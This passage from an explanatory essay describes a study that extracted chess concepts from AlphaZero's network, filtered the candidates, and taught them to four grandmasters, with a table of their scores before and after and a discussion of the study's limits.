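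### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn ideas that only a machine has discovered. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It outputs moves without reasons. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new ideas from the network and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

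They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered. A candidate concept was a pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, along the preferred line. The researchers then discarded most of the candidates:

- They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new positions of the same kind. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
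- They removed another 27.1% of the rest because the patterns found in human games could describe them as well as those in AlphaZero's games. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

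| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defence of Black's king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness meant White could later come out ahead by giving up the queen, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play and two of the four new ones afterwards.

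This is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues rightly call it a proof of concept. Only four grandmasters took part, and no comparison group studied puzzles unrelated to the concepts, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. But the scores may also understate what they learned. According to the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, players in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

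The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do. The researchers didn't explain the concepts in words or name them, and they admit that their own descriptions may not capture the ideas fully. Ferrucci, who thinks an explanation has to convince a listener, might not count this as explanation at all, but the grandmasters seem to have gained some understanding from it.

The grandmasters wanted to learn about chess and didn't need to understand AlphaZero's network. The researchers had to examine the network because the chess ideas were not written down anywhere else. Mathematicians studying Alpöge's map could work from the formulas without studying Fable, unless they wanted to know how Fable found a map that, according to Tao, a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find.
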